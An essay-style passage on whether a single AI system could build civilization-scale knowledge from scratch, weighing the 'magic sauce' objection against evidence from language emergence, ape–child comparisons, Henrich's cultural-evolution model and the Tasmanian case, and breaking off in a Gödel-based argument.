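# Whether one AI system could develop knowledge comparable to human civilization's, and the "magic sauce" objection

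## The claim and the objection, premise by premise

Human beings worked out language, mathematics, science and technology without a teacher from outside the species. Whether a single artificial intelligence (AI) system could do something comparable is disputed. One common reason for answering no is the suspicion that human brains have an ingredient no machine can have, informally called "magic sauce". The dispute draws on evidence from child development, anthropology, neuroscience, the theory of computation and AI research. It is also confusing because people who say "a machine couldn't do that" mean quite different things by "couldn't".

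In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, asks readers to imagine some mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens. They come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in, though they received no new results from outside. They tried ideas, dropped most of them and built on the few they kept, and there is no obvious point at which this process would stop producing new knowledge. In a later essay, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes extends the month to a hundred years and fills the building with a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses for the AI he expects. Byrnes thinks that anyone who opened the doors at the end would find entire new sciences and schools of philosophy.

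A closed AI system can improve at playing games. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind built in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, and it got better the longer it ran. This worked because its programmers had given it the rules of the game and a detector for checkmate, so every game ended with an indisputable result. A source of reliable verdicts outside the learner is an external check. The mathematicians had no external check, only their own sense of whether an idea was coherent. What a closed language model, the kind of AI behind present-day chatbots, would produce depends on where it stores what it learns.

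### How a language model learns

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network: a very long calculation that takes in text and puts out a probability for every word that might come next. The calculation contains adjustable numbers called weights, up to a thousand billion of them by the count in Scientific American's *Will Machines Ever Become Conscious?*. Engineers begin with random weights, so the first predictions are noise. They then run through an enormous body of human writing, and as they go they nudge the weights in whatever direction would have made the actual next word more probable. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that make this sum as large as possible:

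$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the word at position $t$, and the words to the right of the bar are the text so far. (In practice the units are tokens, often fragments of words.) Most developers then train the model further by having it attempt problems with known answers and adjusting the weights to make the working that led to correct answers more likely.

The formula can hold information in the weights, θ, and in the text to the right of the bar. The context window is the amount of that text the model can take into account at one time. Developers ordinarily freeze the weights once training stops, so everything a user tells the model after that, and every note the model writes for its own later use, goes only into the window. Text in the window takes effect immediately, but once it drops out, the model is the same as it was before the text was added.

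A language model with frozen weights, sealed up for a century, would accumulate a large pile of notes, but its weights would not change. Byrnes thinks the notes would not be enough, and he uses a thought experiment to explain why. Suppose engineers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a collection of human writing, train a model on what is left, and then put linear algebra textbooks into its context window. He predicts that the model could not build on the subject. The text passes through a fixed number of layers for each new word, but the ideas in the textbooks build on one another in a long chain. Eigenvectors, for example, make no sense to a reader who has not already grasped matrices and how to multiply them. Because its weights are frozen, the model has to work through the whole chain again at every word. A student who spends several weeks with the same books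 does not, because her brain changes as she reads, and a sentence that baffled her in the first week is familiar by the third.

One of Byrnes's commenters replied, reasonably, that a model can write explanations for itself as it goes and build on them in later steps, and that further training by reward could teach it to write explanations it can use quickly. The commenter granted that current models are bad at this. Byrnes answered that such notes are only more pages of textbook. He acknowledged that nobody had run the experiment, so his claim remains a prediction. His evidence for it is indirect. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which would be odd if a model could learn any subject from its context window. Even if he is right, his claim covers only systems with frozen weights. He deliberately leaves out of the essay any system whose weights keep changing inside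 the sealed room.

This kind of lasting change, in which each new piece of knowledge builds on earlier ones, is called continual learning. People who work on language models often treat it as a problem of keeping track of information, so they propose longer context windows and better note-taking. Byrnes wants the term to cover more. He says that no set of notes could replace the twenty years a fifteen-year-old needs to become a thirty-five-year-old expert.

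### One system, and learning from scratch

In what follows, a single AI system means one trained model with its memory and tools, including any number of copies running together. Copies are included because an operator who has the weights can start a thousand as easily as one, and because the sealed building also held a group of mathematicians. A stricter reading allows only one running copy. The choice determines whether the system should be compared to a society or to a lone person.

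Civilization-scale knowledge is a body of tested, connected and growing knowledge across many fields, comparable in breadth and depth to what humanity has recorded. AlphaZero's knowledge of chess, however deep, doesn't qualify because it covers only one field and doesn't connect to any others.

Here, a learner works from scratch when it acquires knowledge through its own trials, observation and reasoning, with no examples or records made by others. This is narrower than engineers' usage, in which a model is trained from scratch if it starts from random weights, even if it is then fed every book they can find. By the narrower definition, a language model doesn't learn from scratch, and neither does nearly any human being, because both learn from culture. Even the locked-up mathematicians had twenty years of teaching before they were locked up. Humanity as a whole did learn from scratch, so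 it should be compared with a whole AI system, including all its copies. If one copy writes a proof and another studies it, the system has had no outside help, just as humanity had none when later generations read Euclid. The definition excludes outside teaching but allows the learner's starting design to come from elsewhere. Evolution shaped the brain before any child learned anything, and engineers write the learning procedure before any model learns.

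The sealed room therefore comes in two versions, and people arguing about it tend to switch between them. In the first, educated mathematicians go in, and the comparable machine is a model trained on human writing and then cut off. This tests whether a learner can go beyond what it was taught. In the second, small children who have never heard a language go in, and the comparable machine is a network with random weights. Only this version tests learning from scratch, and nobody could run the human half of it. Byrnes's month-long room is an example of the first, easier version.

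Choosing mathematicians makes the room example more persuasive, because mathematics requires little beyond paper. Chemists in the same building would presumably run out of new things to learn much sooner. Humanity had no teacher, but it could experiment on the physical world. The virtual reality that Byrnes gives the occupants of his hundred-year room is only a limited substitute for that, because its physics is whatever its builders already knew how to program.

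### The argument

With the terms fixed, the case that a machine could do it runs as follows.

1. Brains produced human knowledge by dealing with one another and with the world, and they had no outside teacher.
2. Whatever brains contributed, a machine can do.
3. Whatever else contributed (large numbers of people, long stretches of time, ways of passing knowledge on, contact with the world) can be available to a single system.
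4. Therefore a single system could produce civilization-scale knowledge from scratch.

Few people dispute premise 1. Byrnes writes that billions of humans over thousands of years built civilization's knowledge "without angels dropping new training data from the heavens". Humans didn't get their theorems from evolution, though someone might object that it was a teacher of a sort. If it contributed by giving the brain useful tendencies, then whether a machine could have the same tendencies is a question for premise 2.

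The conclusion is weaker than it first appears because "could" sets no limit on time or resources. A system that needed ten thousand years and most of the world's electricity would satisfy it. The argument also assumes that the ingredients would work together in a machine as they did in human history, which the premises don't guarantee. Someone might accept that a machine can reason, and that a data centre can run a million copies of it, but still doubt that the copies would argue with one another as productively as a million people have.

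People who raise the magic-sauce objection reject premise 2. They hold that creating knowledge depends on a feature of human brains that no machine can replicate. Defenders of the premise usually make two arguments, both of which appear in *Isn’t there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The first is that brains are made of parts. Nobody yet understands the principles by which the hundreds of trillions of connections between neurons work, but that is no sign that they can't be copied. The second is that copying may be unnecessary. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by finding winning moves in a very different way from him.

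Neither branch settles the matter by itself. Brains have parts, so some physical device could probably do what they do, but it doesn't follow that a digital computer could, and a determined sceptic will ask for an argument on that point. Deep Blue shows that there is more than one way to play chess well, but chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, unlike working out what to believe about the economy. Still, the two branches together make the objection hard to defend. The objector has to show that creating knowledge depends on something remarkable in the brain, that no machine could have it, and that no substitute would serve.

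A separate objection is to premise 3. On this view, knowledge grows through a society, a sort of collective brain in which ideas pass between many people and across generations, and one system can't replace that. The objection doesn't assume that neurons are special. It applies equally to a solitary human genius, who presumably wouldn't get from counting to calculus in one lifetime without other people's help. It is strongest if "single system" means that only one copy is running. If multiple copies count, the question becomes whether a crowd of near-identical minds can do what a crowd of different ones did.

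The two objections are easy to confuse. "No AI could have come up with science, because science took billions of people thousands of years" is about the number of people and the time involved, though it sounds like a claim about the limits of machines. It doesn't challenge premise 2. Likewise, proof that a computer could reproduce everything in a human brain would have no bearing on premise 3.

### Never, not this kind, not yet

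The other source of confusion is the word "cannot". Some people mean that no machine will ever do it, whatever its design, and only this claim is magic sauce in the strict sense. Others mean that the machines companies are building now won't do it, and they expect that something else will be needed. Others mean only that it hasn't happened yet and will take a while.

The strict objection, "never", is a claim about every machine that anyone could possibly build. It depends on the more careful arguments that philosophers and mathematicians have made for it, from logic and from the theory of computation. Its opponents like to make it sound silly. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, from the same online supplement, presents an easily answered caricature, an imaginary sceptic who doubts that silicon atoms could duplicate the "vital essence" of art made by brains.

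"Not this kind" is much more widely held. According to a May 2025 press report reposted on Slashdot, more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, thought the methods then in use were unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The respondents were judging those methods, which can change, though people sometimes cite figures like this as if experts doubted that machines could match the mind. Someone who is certain that language models are a dead end can still be certain that some other program will succeed.

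It doesn't follow, either, that the other program is far away. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander grants for the sake of argument that language models can never become AGI and that a new paradigm is necessary, then asks how new it would have to be. He pictures the history of AI as an evolutionary tree, with landmarks that include modern deep learning from about 2010, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) from 2017, and models that reason at length before they answer from 2024. If the missing paradigm branches off close to the present models, needing it may mean a delay of a few years. Alexander chose the landmarks himself, and someone who believes the missing piece lies further back, before neural networks took their present form, would draw the tree differently. But he is right that the claim of a long delay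 needs its own argument.

Most of the "not yet" talk is now about continual learning. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) says researchers often name it as a major missing component, but treats it as near enough to plan for. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* collects the opposing forecasts from 2025. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a huge problem that would last beyond the next few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Amodei thought it less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel's position shows that "not yet" need not mean "never". In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he complains at length about what models lack, but still expects actual AGI within a decade or two.

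Different evidence bears on each claim. One machine of any design that built up a science from scratch would refute "never", but it would refute "not this kind" only if it were a language model. Even a long list of things that language models fail at is only weak evidence for "never", because it covers a single design at a single moment. Enthusiasts err in the other direction when they treat a refutation of "never" as proof of "soon".

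### Magic sauce and secret sauce

"Magic sauce" is not a technical term and has no known author. "Secret sauce" has a documented use in AI, with nearly the opposite meaning. It refers to a feature of human brains that explains their success and that engineers could copy once they understood it.

The phrase belongs to a debate about how fast AI will improve. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, an entry in Issa Rice's wiki on AI safety, traces the underlying disagreement to an exchange between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Believers in a secret sauce think that intelligence is fairly simple and that a few large insights separate present machines from generally intelligent ones. Hanson's side points out that most innovation, in most fields, consists of many small gains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* covers the next round, in which the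 AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the case for gradual progress with a 2018 essay.

The main evidence for a secret sauce is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises the argument: chimp and human brains are biologically very similar, and the change from one to the other was quick by evolutionary standards, yet the two species use their intelligence so differently that some compact extra ingredient looks likely. Rice's wiki adds that the human genome is about 750 megabytes, which limits how much information could be built into a brain before it starts to learn, and that only part of the genome concerns the brain. The genome's size is decent evidence that whatever evolution supplied is small enough to copy. The chimp comparison is weaker evidence, because the same facts would also fit if human brains were only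 slightly better and the accumulation of culture produced the rest of the difference.

People who believe in a secret sauce are often the most convinced that machines will overtake us. They worry that somebody will find the recipe and that progress will then be sudden. People who believe in magic sauce think there is no recipe to find, so the two groups can agree on every fact about what brains do today and still expect opposite futures. Some writers think existing machines already have the secret sauce. Scientific American suggests that it may be predicting the next word, at least so long as the algorithms can feed, "like vampires", on what humanity has already written. That is a major qualification, because a system that had to learn from scratch would have no human writing to draw on.

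In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes says the "magic ingredient" in human mathematics is discernment, the ability to judge whether an idea is plausible and worth keeping when nothing external settles the matter. The phrase could be mistaken for "magic sauce", but when he imagines a reader protesting that chatbots already judge ideas quite well, he replies that he never said they lacked discernment. His complaint was that the AI models available to the public when he wrote couldn't propose ideas, select among them and keep accumulating the results to any significant degree. He allowed that they might do all of this within a year, and he thought an AI that did could go arbitrarily far beyond existing human knowledge. In the comments under his 2026 essay, he is more definite about where the ability will come from. He expects that somebody will eventually invent real continual learning, and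 that it will be a learning algorithm written in ordinary program code.

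## What people achieve alone and what they achieve through culture

According to Premise 1, human knowledge came from brains interacting with one another and with the world, but the premise doesn't specify how much any one brain contributed. If a person could get most of the way to mathematics alone, a machine would have to match an ability found in a single brain. But if people make almost no progress alone, then much of what looks like a special power of the brain is the work of many people over a long time, which leaves less for magic sauce to explain.

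Nobody can ethically raise a child without culture to find out. The evidence is therefore indirect, and some of it is bad.

### Children without a language

The most famous case is a girl whom researchers called Genie. Her father kept her shut in a room in a Los Angeles suburb from before she was two until 1970, when she was thirteen, and beat her for making noise. The linguist Susan Curtiss, who worked with her for several years afterwards, found that she learned many words and could combine them well enough to be understood, but she never acquired the ordinary grammar of English. People often cite her as proof that a brain without other people achieves very little.

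Genie is poor evidence for anything so general. She went without decent food, exercise and affection as well as conversation, and nobody could establish whether she had been developing normally before her confinement. Another girl, known as Isabelle, spent her first six and a half years shut away in Ohio with a mother who was deaf and did not speak. According to the sociologist Kingsley Davis, Isabelle had roughly caught up with other children her age about two years after she got out. She was younger than Genie when she got out, and she had had company, so the two cases can't show which difference explains why she caught up. Neither girl had invented a full language by the time she got out, although Isabelle and her mother had gestured to each other.

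Deaf children with hearing parents make a better test, because most of them have food, toys and a family that loves them. When nobody around them signs, many invent a system of gestures called homesign. The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow found that homesigners put their gestures in a regular order and reused parts of them in new combinations. Their mothers' gestures were less regular, so the children can't simply have copied the structure.

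A homesign system stays small, though, and lacks some things that seem too obvious to need inventing. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) tested adult homesigners in Nicaragua who had jobs and handled money. They could show on their fingers roughly how many objects they had seen, but above three they were often slightly wrong. Nobody had taught them a counting sequence, and they hadn't worked out a reliable one, although they lived among people who count. This is stronger evidence than Genie's case against the idea that a clever brain would get to arithmetic unaided, because these people hadn't been abused as she was.

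Homesigners in Nicaragua created a shared language after schools brought them together. Until the 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another. Then a special-education school in Managua began to take in more deaf children, and a vocational school for adolescents followed. The teachers tried to teach lip-reading and spoken Spanish, with little success. The pupils developed their own language without adult teaching, from the gestures they used with one another in the yard and on the bus.

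Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek (2004) compared people who had joined this community at different times by asking them to watch and retell a cartoon in which a cat swallows a bowling ball and rolls down a street. Signers from the first cohort, who had arrived by the early 1980s, mostly showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement, much as hearing Nicaraguans do when they gesture while speaking. Signers from later cohorts tended to split the event into two signs made in sequence, one for rolling and one for going down. The split version looks less like the event, but it is more useful because a signer can combine "roll" or "down" with other signs to describe other events. The later children had reorganised the signing they learned from the older pupils, who were adults by then and largely kept to the old way.

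In an online exchange with a critic, Byrnes wrote that a correct theory of the cortex, run as a simulation, could do everything the cortex does, including inventing new sciences. The critic objected that a human brain is useless without five to fifteen years of training, most of it from adults. Byrnes answered that some bright, energetic people will teach themselves to expert level if they have a library. The critic replied that those people had learned to talk by imitating adults and had grown up among books and tools that others had made, and that he or she knew of no brilliant people who had been feral children. The critic also doubted that anyone "invented" language the way a programmer invents an algorithm, since it probably took centuries or millennia. Byrnes pointed to Nicaragua, where children with no grammatical language to copy had made one.

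Each of them was right about a different situation. Feral children are weak evidence about what one brain can do without company. The deaf pupils in Nicaragua had company but no finished language to imitate, and they made a language anyway, which refutes the claim that children need a finished one. It doesn't show that a single child could have done it, and homesign suggests that a single child couldn't. The pupils also had plenty of other culture. They came from hearing families, used money, wore shoes, and met at an institution that other people had set up.

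Language may also be an unusually favourable case, because children might have a built-in tendency to learn it readily. It would be surprising if they had one for chemistry. Still, the critic's estimate of centuries or millennia looks far too long, since a couple of school generations were enough for a language to develop.

### Toddlers and apes

The homesigners had human brains but lacked part of human culture. Comparing apes with children, preferably before schooling has changed the children's brains, is a way to look for what the brain itself contributes.

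*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compares two hypotheses. The general intelligence hypothesis is that a bigger brain makes people better at everything, so children should outperform apes on every kind of task. The cultural intelligence hypothesis is that small children deal with objects about as well as apes do, but have an early talent for learning from people, communicating with them and working out what they want, which they then use to learn everything else. On this view, a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills.

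The researchers gave the same sixteen tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included tracking a reward as a tester moved it between cups, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and solving a puzzle after watching a person solve it. Each individual spent three to five hours on the tests, spread over several days. The scores are proportions of correct responses.

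| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Understanding which tools work | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| All social tasks | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Learning a solution by watching | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The children matched the chimpanzees exactly on physical tasks and scored twice as high on social ones. This closely fits the cultural hypothesis, but both results depend on a few trials. The tie on physical tasks depends heavily on the stick task, which each individual tried only once. The children did better on all three of the other tasks about cause and effect, averaging about 0.80 to the chimpanzees' 0.63. Learning by watching made up a third of the social score but consisted of only three trials. Without it, the children's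 social lead shrinks from 38 points to about 20, which is still large.

Herrmann and colleagues noticed the problem with cause and effect themselves. They allowed that the distinctive human ability might be a general grasp of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. That ability would belong to the individual brain, and it would be useful to a scientist working alone or with others.

The study compared toddlers with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average and mostly well past infancy, so a tie doesn't mean that a human adult without culture would think like a chimpanzee. The children had also been talking for about a year, so they had already absorbed a fair amount of culture. The study does establish that by two and a half, long before school, children are far better than apes at learning from people.

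Modern children's talent for absorbing knowledge may be a result of culture as well as a cause of it, which is another reason not to infer too much about history from that talent. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to an essay on evolution and AI, points out that thousands of generations of people have evolved in surroundings that culture had already changed. It draws a comparison with dogs. Chihuahuas are harmless and loyal, but we shouldn't conclude that their wolf ancestors began to be domesticated because they were unusually harmless.

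### The ratchet and the collective brain

Michael Tomasello, one of the psychologists behind the ape study, compares human culture to a ratchet, a wheel with a catch that lets it turn forwards but not back. Somebody improves a tool, others copy it accurately enough to preserve the improvement, and the next improvement starts from there. Cumulative culture is this build-up of knowledge over generations beyond what any individual could invent alone. Chimpanzees have local traditions, such as ways of cracking nuts, but there is little sign that these build on one another to anything like the same degree.

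The cultural ratchet needs both invention and faithful copying. Tomasello emphasizes copying, arguing that many animals invent clever tricks but that a trick rarely outlives its inventor in a form that others can improve.

Michael Muthukrishna and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich go further and treat a whole society as a collective brain. On their account, new ideas come mostly from lucky accidents, small improvements and the combination of ideas that already exist. All of these become more frequent when more people are in contact, when they copy one another more accurately and when they differ in what they know. A lone genius, in this picture, is usually someone who stands where several streams of other people's ideas meet. Newton fits reasonably well, since he had studied Descartes's geometry and John Wallis's work on infinite series shortly before he arrived at calculus. (Plenty of other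 people had access to the same books, of course, and most of them didn't arrive at calculus.)

Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues tested part of this in the laboratory in 2013. They asked people to reproduce a complicated picture with unfamiliar image-editing software. The participants formed a chain of ten "generations", each of which could learn from the one before. Newcomers had either one teacher or five from the previous generation. Skill rose over the ten generations with five teachers but did not improve with one. By the last generation, everyone who had had five teachers did better than everyone who had had one. In a second experiment, the researchers first trained people to tie difficult knots, and newcomers with one teacher lost the skill more often than those with five.

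These experiments varied the number of teachers, not the size of the population, and a larger population would not help if its members never learned from one another. Every participant had also already absorbed a lifetime of culture, including some idea of what a computer menu is. Still, the result shows that people of ordinary ability can reach quite different levels of skill purely because of how many others they could learn from.

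### Why a skill needs a minimum number of people

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models how group size could have this effect. The model is simple enough to derive in full.

Henrich's model describes a group of N learners who each have some level of skill, z, which could measure how straight their arrow shafts are or how many knots they can tie. Henrich (2006) later explained that he meant "skill" to include knowledge. Each new learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but occasionally a learner misunderstands in a lucky way, or experiments, and ends up better than the expert.

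Henrich describes this scatter with the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its peak lies a distance α below the expert's skill, so α is the typical loss in copying. Its width, β, measures how much attempts differ from one another. The average lies 0.577β above the peak, which is where the constant in the result comes from.

Suppose the group's present skills follow such a curve, with its peak at a. The chance that one person's skill is below some level x is

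$$\exp\left(-e^{-(x-a)/\beta}\right)$$

The chance that all N people are below x is this expression multiplied by itself N times, which gives

$$\exp\left(-N e^{-(x-a)/\beta}\right) = \exp\left(-e^{-(x-a-\beta\ln N)/\beta}\right)$$

This is the same curve again, with its peak moved up by β ln N. So the best person in the group is, on average, β ln N better than the average person. If everyone could copy the expert perfectly, the group's average would rise by that amount in one generation. Imperfect copying then changes it by −α + 0.577β. Adding the two gives the change in the group's average skill:

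$$\Delta \bar z = \beta\ln N + (-\alpha + 0.577\beta) = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

The skill improves if this is positive and decays if it is negative. Setting it to zero gives the number of learners at which the skill just holds steady:

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

If a skill's typical loss is seven times the spread of attempts, α/β is 7 and the threshold is e to the power 6.423, or about 616 people. The skill slowly improves with 700 learners and slowly disappears with 500. Each increase of one in the ratio multiplies the threshold by about 2.7, so the threshold is about 83 people at a ratio of 5 and about 1,670 at a ratio of 8.

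Oddly, the formula implies that it helps if people misunderstand an expert in different ways, because a larger β means more chances of a lucky mistake. If each master has only one apprentice (N = 1), the logarithm is zero and the skill declines unless the typical loss in copying is tiny. Henrich also concludes that a talented person in a small group may invent a better technique, and someone else may reinvent it later, but copying errors will keep wiping it out if too few people are learning. Archaeologists might then find no trace of it.

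Everyone in this model has the same kind of brain, so whether a group advances or declines depends only on N and on how hard the skill is to copy.

### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and fishing nets.

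The Tasmanians' own ancestors appear to have had more as well. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and fifteen for every bone tool in layers about 4,000 years old. By about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools. Fish bones disappear from the record around the same time, and early European visitors reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. Some archaeologists suspect that the older fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, so the Tasmanians may never have fished, which Henrich thinks would be just as puzzling. Meanwhile, the Tasmanians' stone tools got smaller and finer.

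The model accounts for both trends. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, leaves out the children, assumes that men and women learned different crafts, and arrives at 800 to 1,000 learners for any one skill. If the number of learners had fallen from 4,000 to 1,000 when the sea rose, a hard skill with a ratio of 8 would have gone from gaining 0.87β a generation to losing 0.52β. An easy skill with a ratio of 5 would have kept improving, but more slowly. So stone tools could have improved while people forgot how to make bone ones.

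He also disputes the idea that the Tasmanians simply gave up things they didn't need. The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar but colder maritime climate. They fished with spears and nets, sewed clothes, and made bone-tipped arrows in fourteen steps, using seven different tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had stayed in touch with the groups to their north.

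Critics have attacked nearly every part of this. The anthropologist Read (2012) concluded that neither the Tasmanian data nor data on fishing tools from Oceania support the model. He and a co-author argued in *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution* that the model would need implausibly high levels of skill to work as claimed. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) made the broadest attack in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They say that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters and threading shell necklaces, all of which are harder. The two sides also disagree about the boats. Vaesen and colleagues list seaworthy bark canoes among the things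 that Tasmanians could make, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along by swimming beside them.

If Vaesen and colleagues are right about the bone points, Tasmania is close to the opposite of what the model predicts, since an easy skill vanished while harder ones survived. Henrich and eight co-authors replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, but they left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it. That may be true, but people should stop telling the Tasmanian story as though it were settled.

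The critics' other target is the assumption that everyone copies the best person. Field studies suggest that in small societies children learn mostly from their parents, and Vaesen and colleagues report that group size has no effect on skill if people copy only their parents. Henrich had considered this in 2004. He let learners copy the expert a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, and got

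$$\Delta \bar z = p\left[-\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)\right]$$

Change is slower, but the threshold stays the same, so even a little copying of experts would be enough. The reply relies on this result. But the formula gives no change when p is zero, which can only be right if children lose nothing, on average, when they copy their parents. If copying a parent is as lossy as copying an expert, the same derivation gives pβ ln N − α + 0.577β instead. For a skill with a ratio of 7 and learners who copy the expert half the time, the threshold then rises from 616 people to about 379,000, which is absurd for hunter-gatherers. Parents may well be easier to copy than strangers, since a child watches them for years. Still, the size of the threshold depends so heavily on details like this that 616 is best treated as an illustration.

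Vaesen and colleagues also reviewed the studies that had compared group size with the complexity of people's tools while allowing for at least one other explanation. Of the eight they found, two supported an effect of population and six did not. In four of those six, the only thing that mattered was how risky the environment was. Henrich and colleagues objected that the negative studies had used census figures, while the theory is about the number of people who share information. A small band that trades and marries with its neighbours may belong to a very large pool of learners. The objection is fair, but nobody has a reliable way to measure the size of a prehistoric information network, which makes the theory hard to refute.

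So the claim that larger populations develop more complex tools has mixed support at best. The claim that people retain skills better when they can learn from several others has much stronger support, because experiments support it directly and it doesn't depend on the history of bone points.

### What culture needs from a brain

The brain still matters, since a society of pigeons, however large and well connected, would not produce a bicycle. The experiments and the model both start with human learners. MacLean (2016) separates two questions that are often confused here: how accumulated culture has changed what our species can do, and how humans became such cultural animals in the first place. The collective brain is an answer to the first question but not the second, so someone who believes in a special feature of the brain should focus on the second.

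Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, focuses on the individual. He starts with Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. Wallace thought that abstract intelligence was of no use to early humans and that only an intelligent designer could explain it, which is an extreme version of the magic sauce idea. Pinker replies that intelligence was useful from the start. Plants and animals have defences, such as poison, speed and thick hides, that change only over evolutionary time, while people can work out ways around them within a lifetime, such as traps and weapons. He calls this way of living the cognitive niche. It also relies on cooperation, but in his account people make progress largely because they understand what they are doing.

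Henrich, by contrast, thinks that understanding soon stops producing improvements. He concluded from living among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon that a group needs only a few generations to find most of the improvements that ordinary experience can suggest. The rest are not intuitive, and people find them through lucky errors and occasional experiments. Henrich and Pinker disagree about where improvements come from, and the answer probably depends on what people are improving. A basket-maker might well find a better weave by misremembering the old one, but it is much harder to believe that anyone found a proof of Pythagoras's theorem by miscopying a worse one. Pinker's view seems to apply more the further a field is from handicraft, and civilization-scale knowledge includes much that is far from handicraft.

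Henrich's model also implicitly relies on a mental ability, because it assumes that every learner can tell who the most skilled person is. This is not too difficult when there are external checks, and he suggests some, such as the number of tapirs a hunter has killed or the sacks of wheat someone gets from a field. But a student choosing between two philosophers, or two untested theories of heat, has no such check. If students chose at random, β ln N would drop out of the equation, and a larger population would bring no benefit. For knowledge of that kind, the ratchet depends on people who can recognise a better idea, an ability Byrnes called discernment.

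None of this requires an ability that other animals entirely lack. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports that researchers have now found most of the supposedly unique capacities behind cumulative culture, such as teaching and understanding other minds, in other species to some degree, with humans at the top of a continuum. A modest difference in how well animals copy could still have had enormous effects, because the ratchet is so sensitive to losses. In Henrich's formula, with 1,000 learners, a skill improves at a ratio of 7 but decays at a ratio of 8. Any small change in the brain that moved a species from 8 to 7 would make its tools start improving instead of getting worse, even though each individual would seem only slightly cleverer than before.

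That reduces what a special feature of the individual brain has to explain. Nobody has produced science alone, so the feature only has to explain how a child learns from other people far better than a chimpanzee does, and how an adult sometimes improves on what she has learned and can tell that it is an improvement. Nobody fully understands these abilities, but they amount to much less than civilization, and the scale of what billions of people did with them doesn't support the argument that no machine could have them.

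## Arguments that no machine could do what a brain does

Even a modest ability, such as a child's ability to learn from other people or an adult's ability to improve on what she has learned, might depend on something in the brain that no machine could have. Several philosophers, mathematicians and physicists have argued for this strict version of the magic-sauce objection. Whether their arguments succeed depends on whether their premises are true.

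### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The most famous of these arguments starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements, so exact that a machine could check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system that can handle a certain amount of arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements in its own language. Gödel's second theorem is that such a system can't prove its own consistency.

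Gödel found a way to code statements about proofs as statements about whole numbers. For any such system F, he could then build an arithmetical statement, G, that amounts to "F has no proof of this statement". If F proved G, F could also prove that a proof of G exists. This contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G, which makes G true.

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that, for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, people can see the truth of a statement the machine can't prove. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* and *Shadows of the Mind*.

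1. Suppose a machine could produce exactly the mathematics that a human mathematician can. Then some formal system F captures everything she can prove.
2. If F is consistent, it can't prove its own statement G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So she knows something that F can't prove, and no machine matches her.

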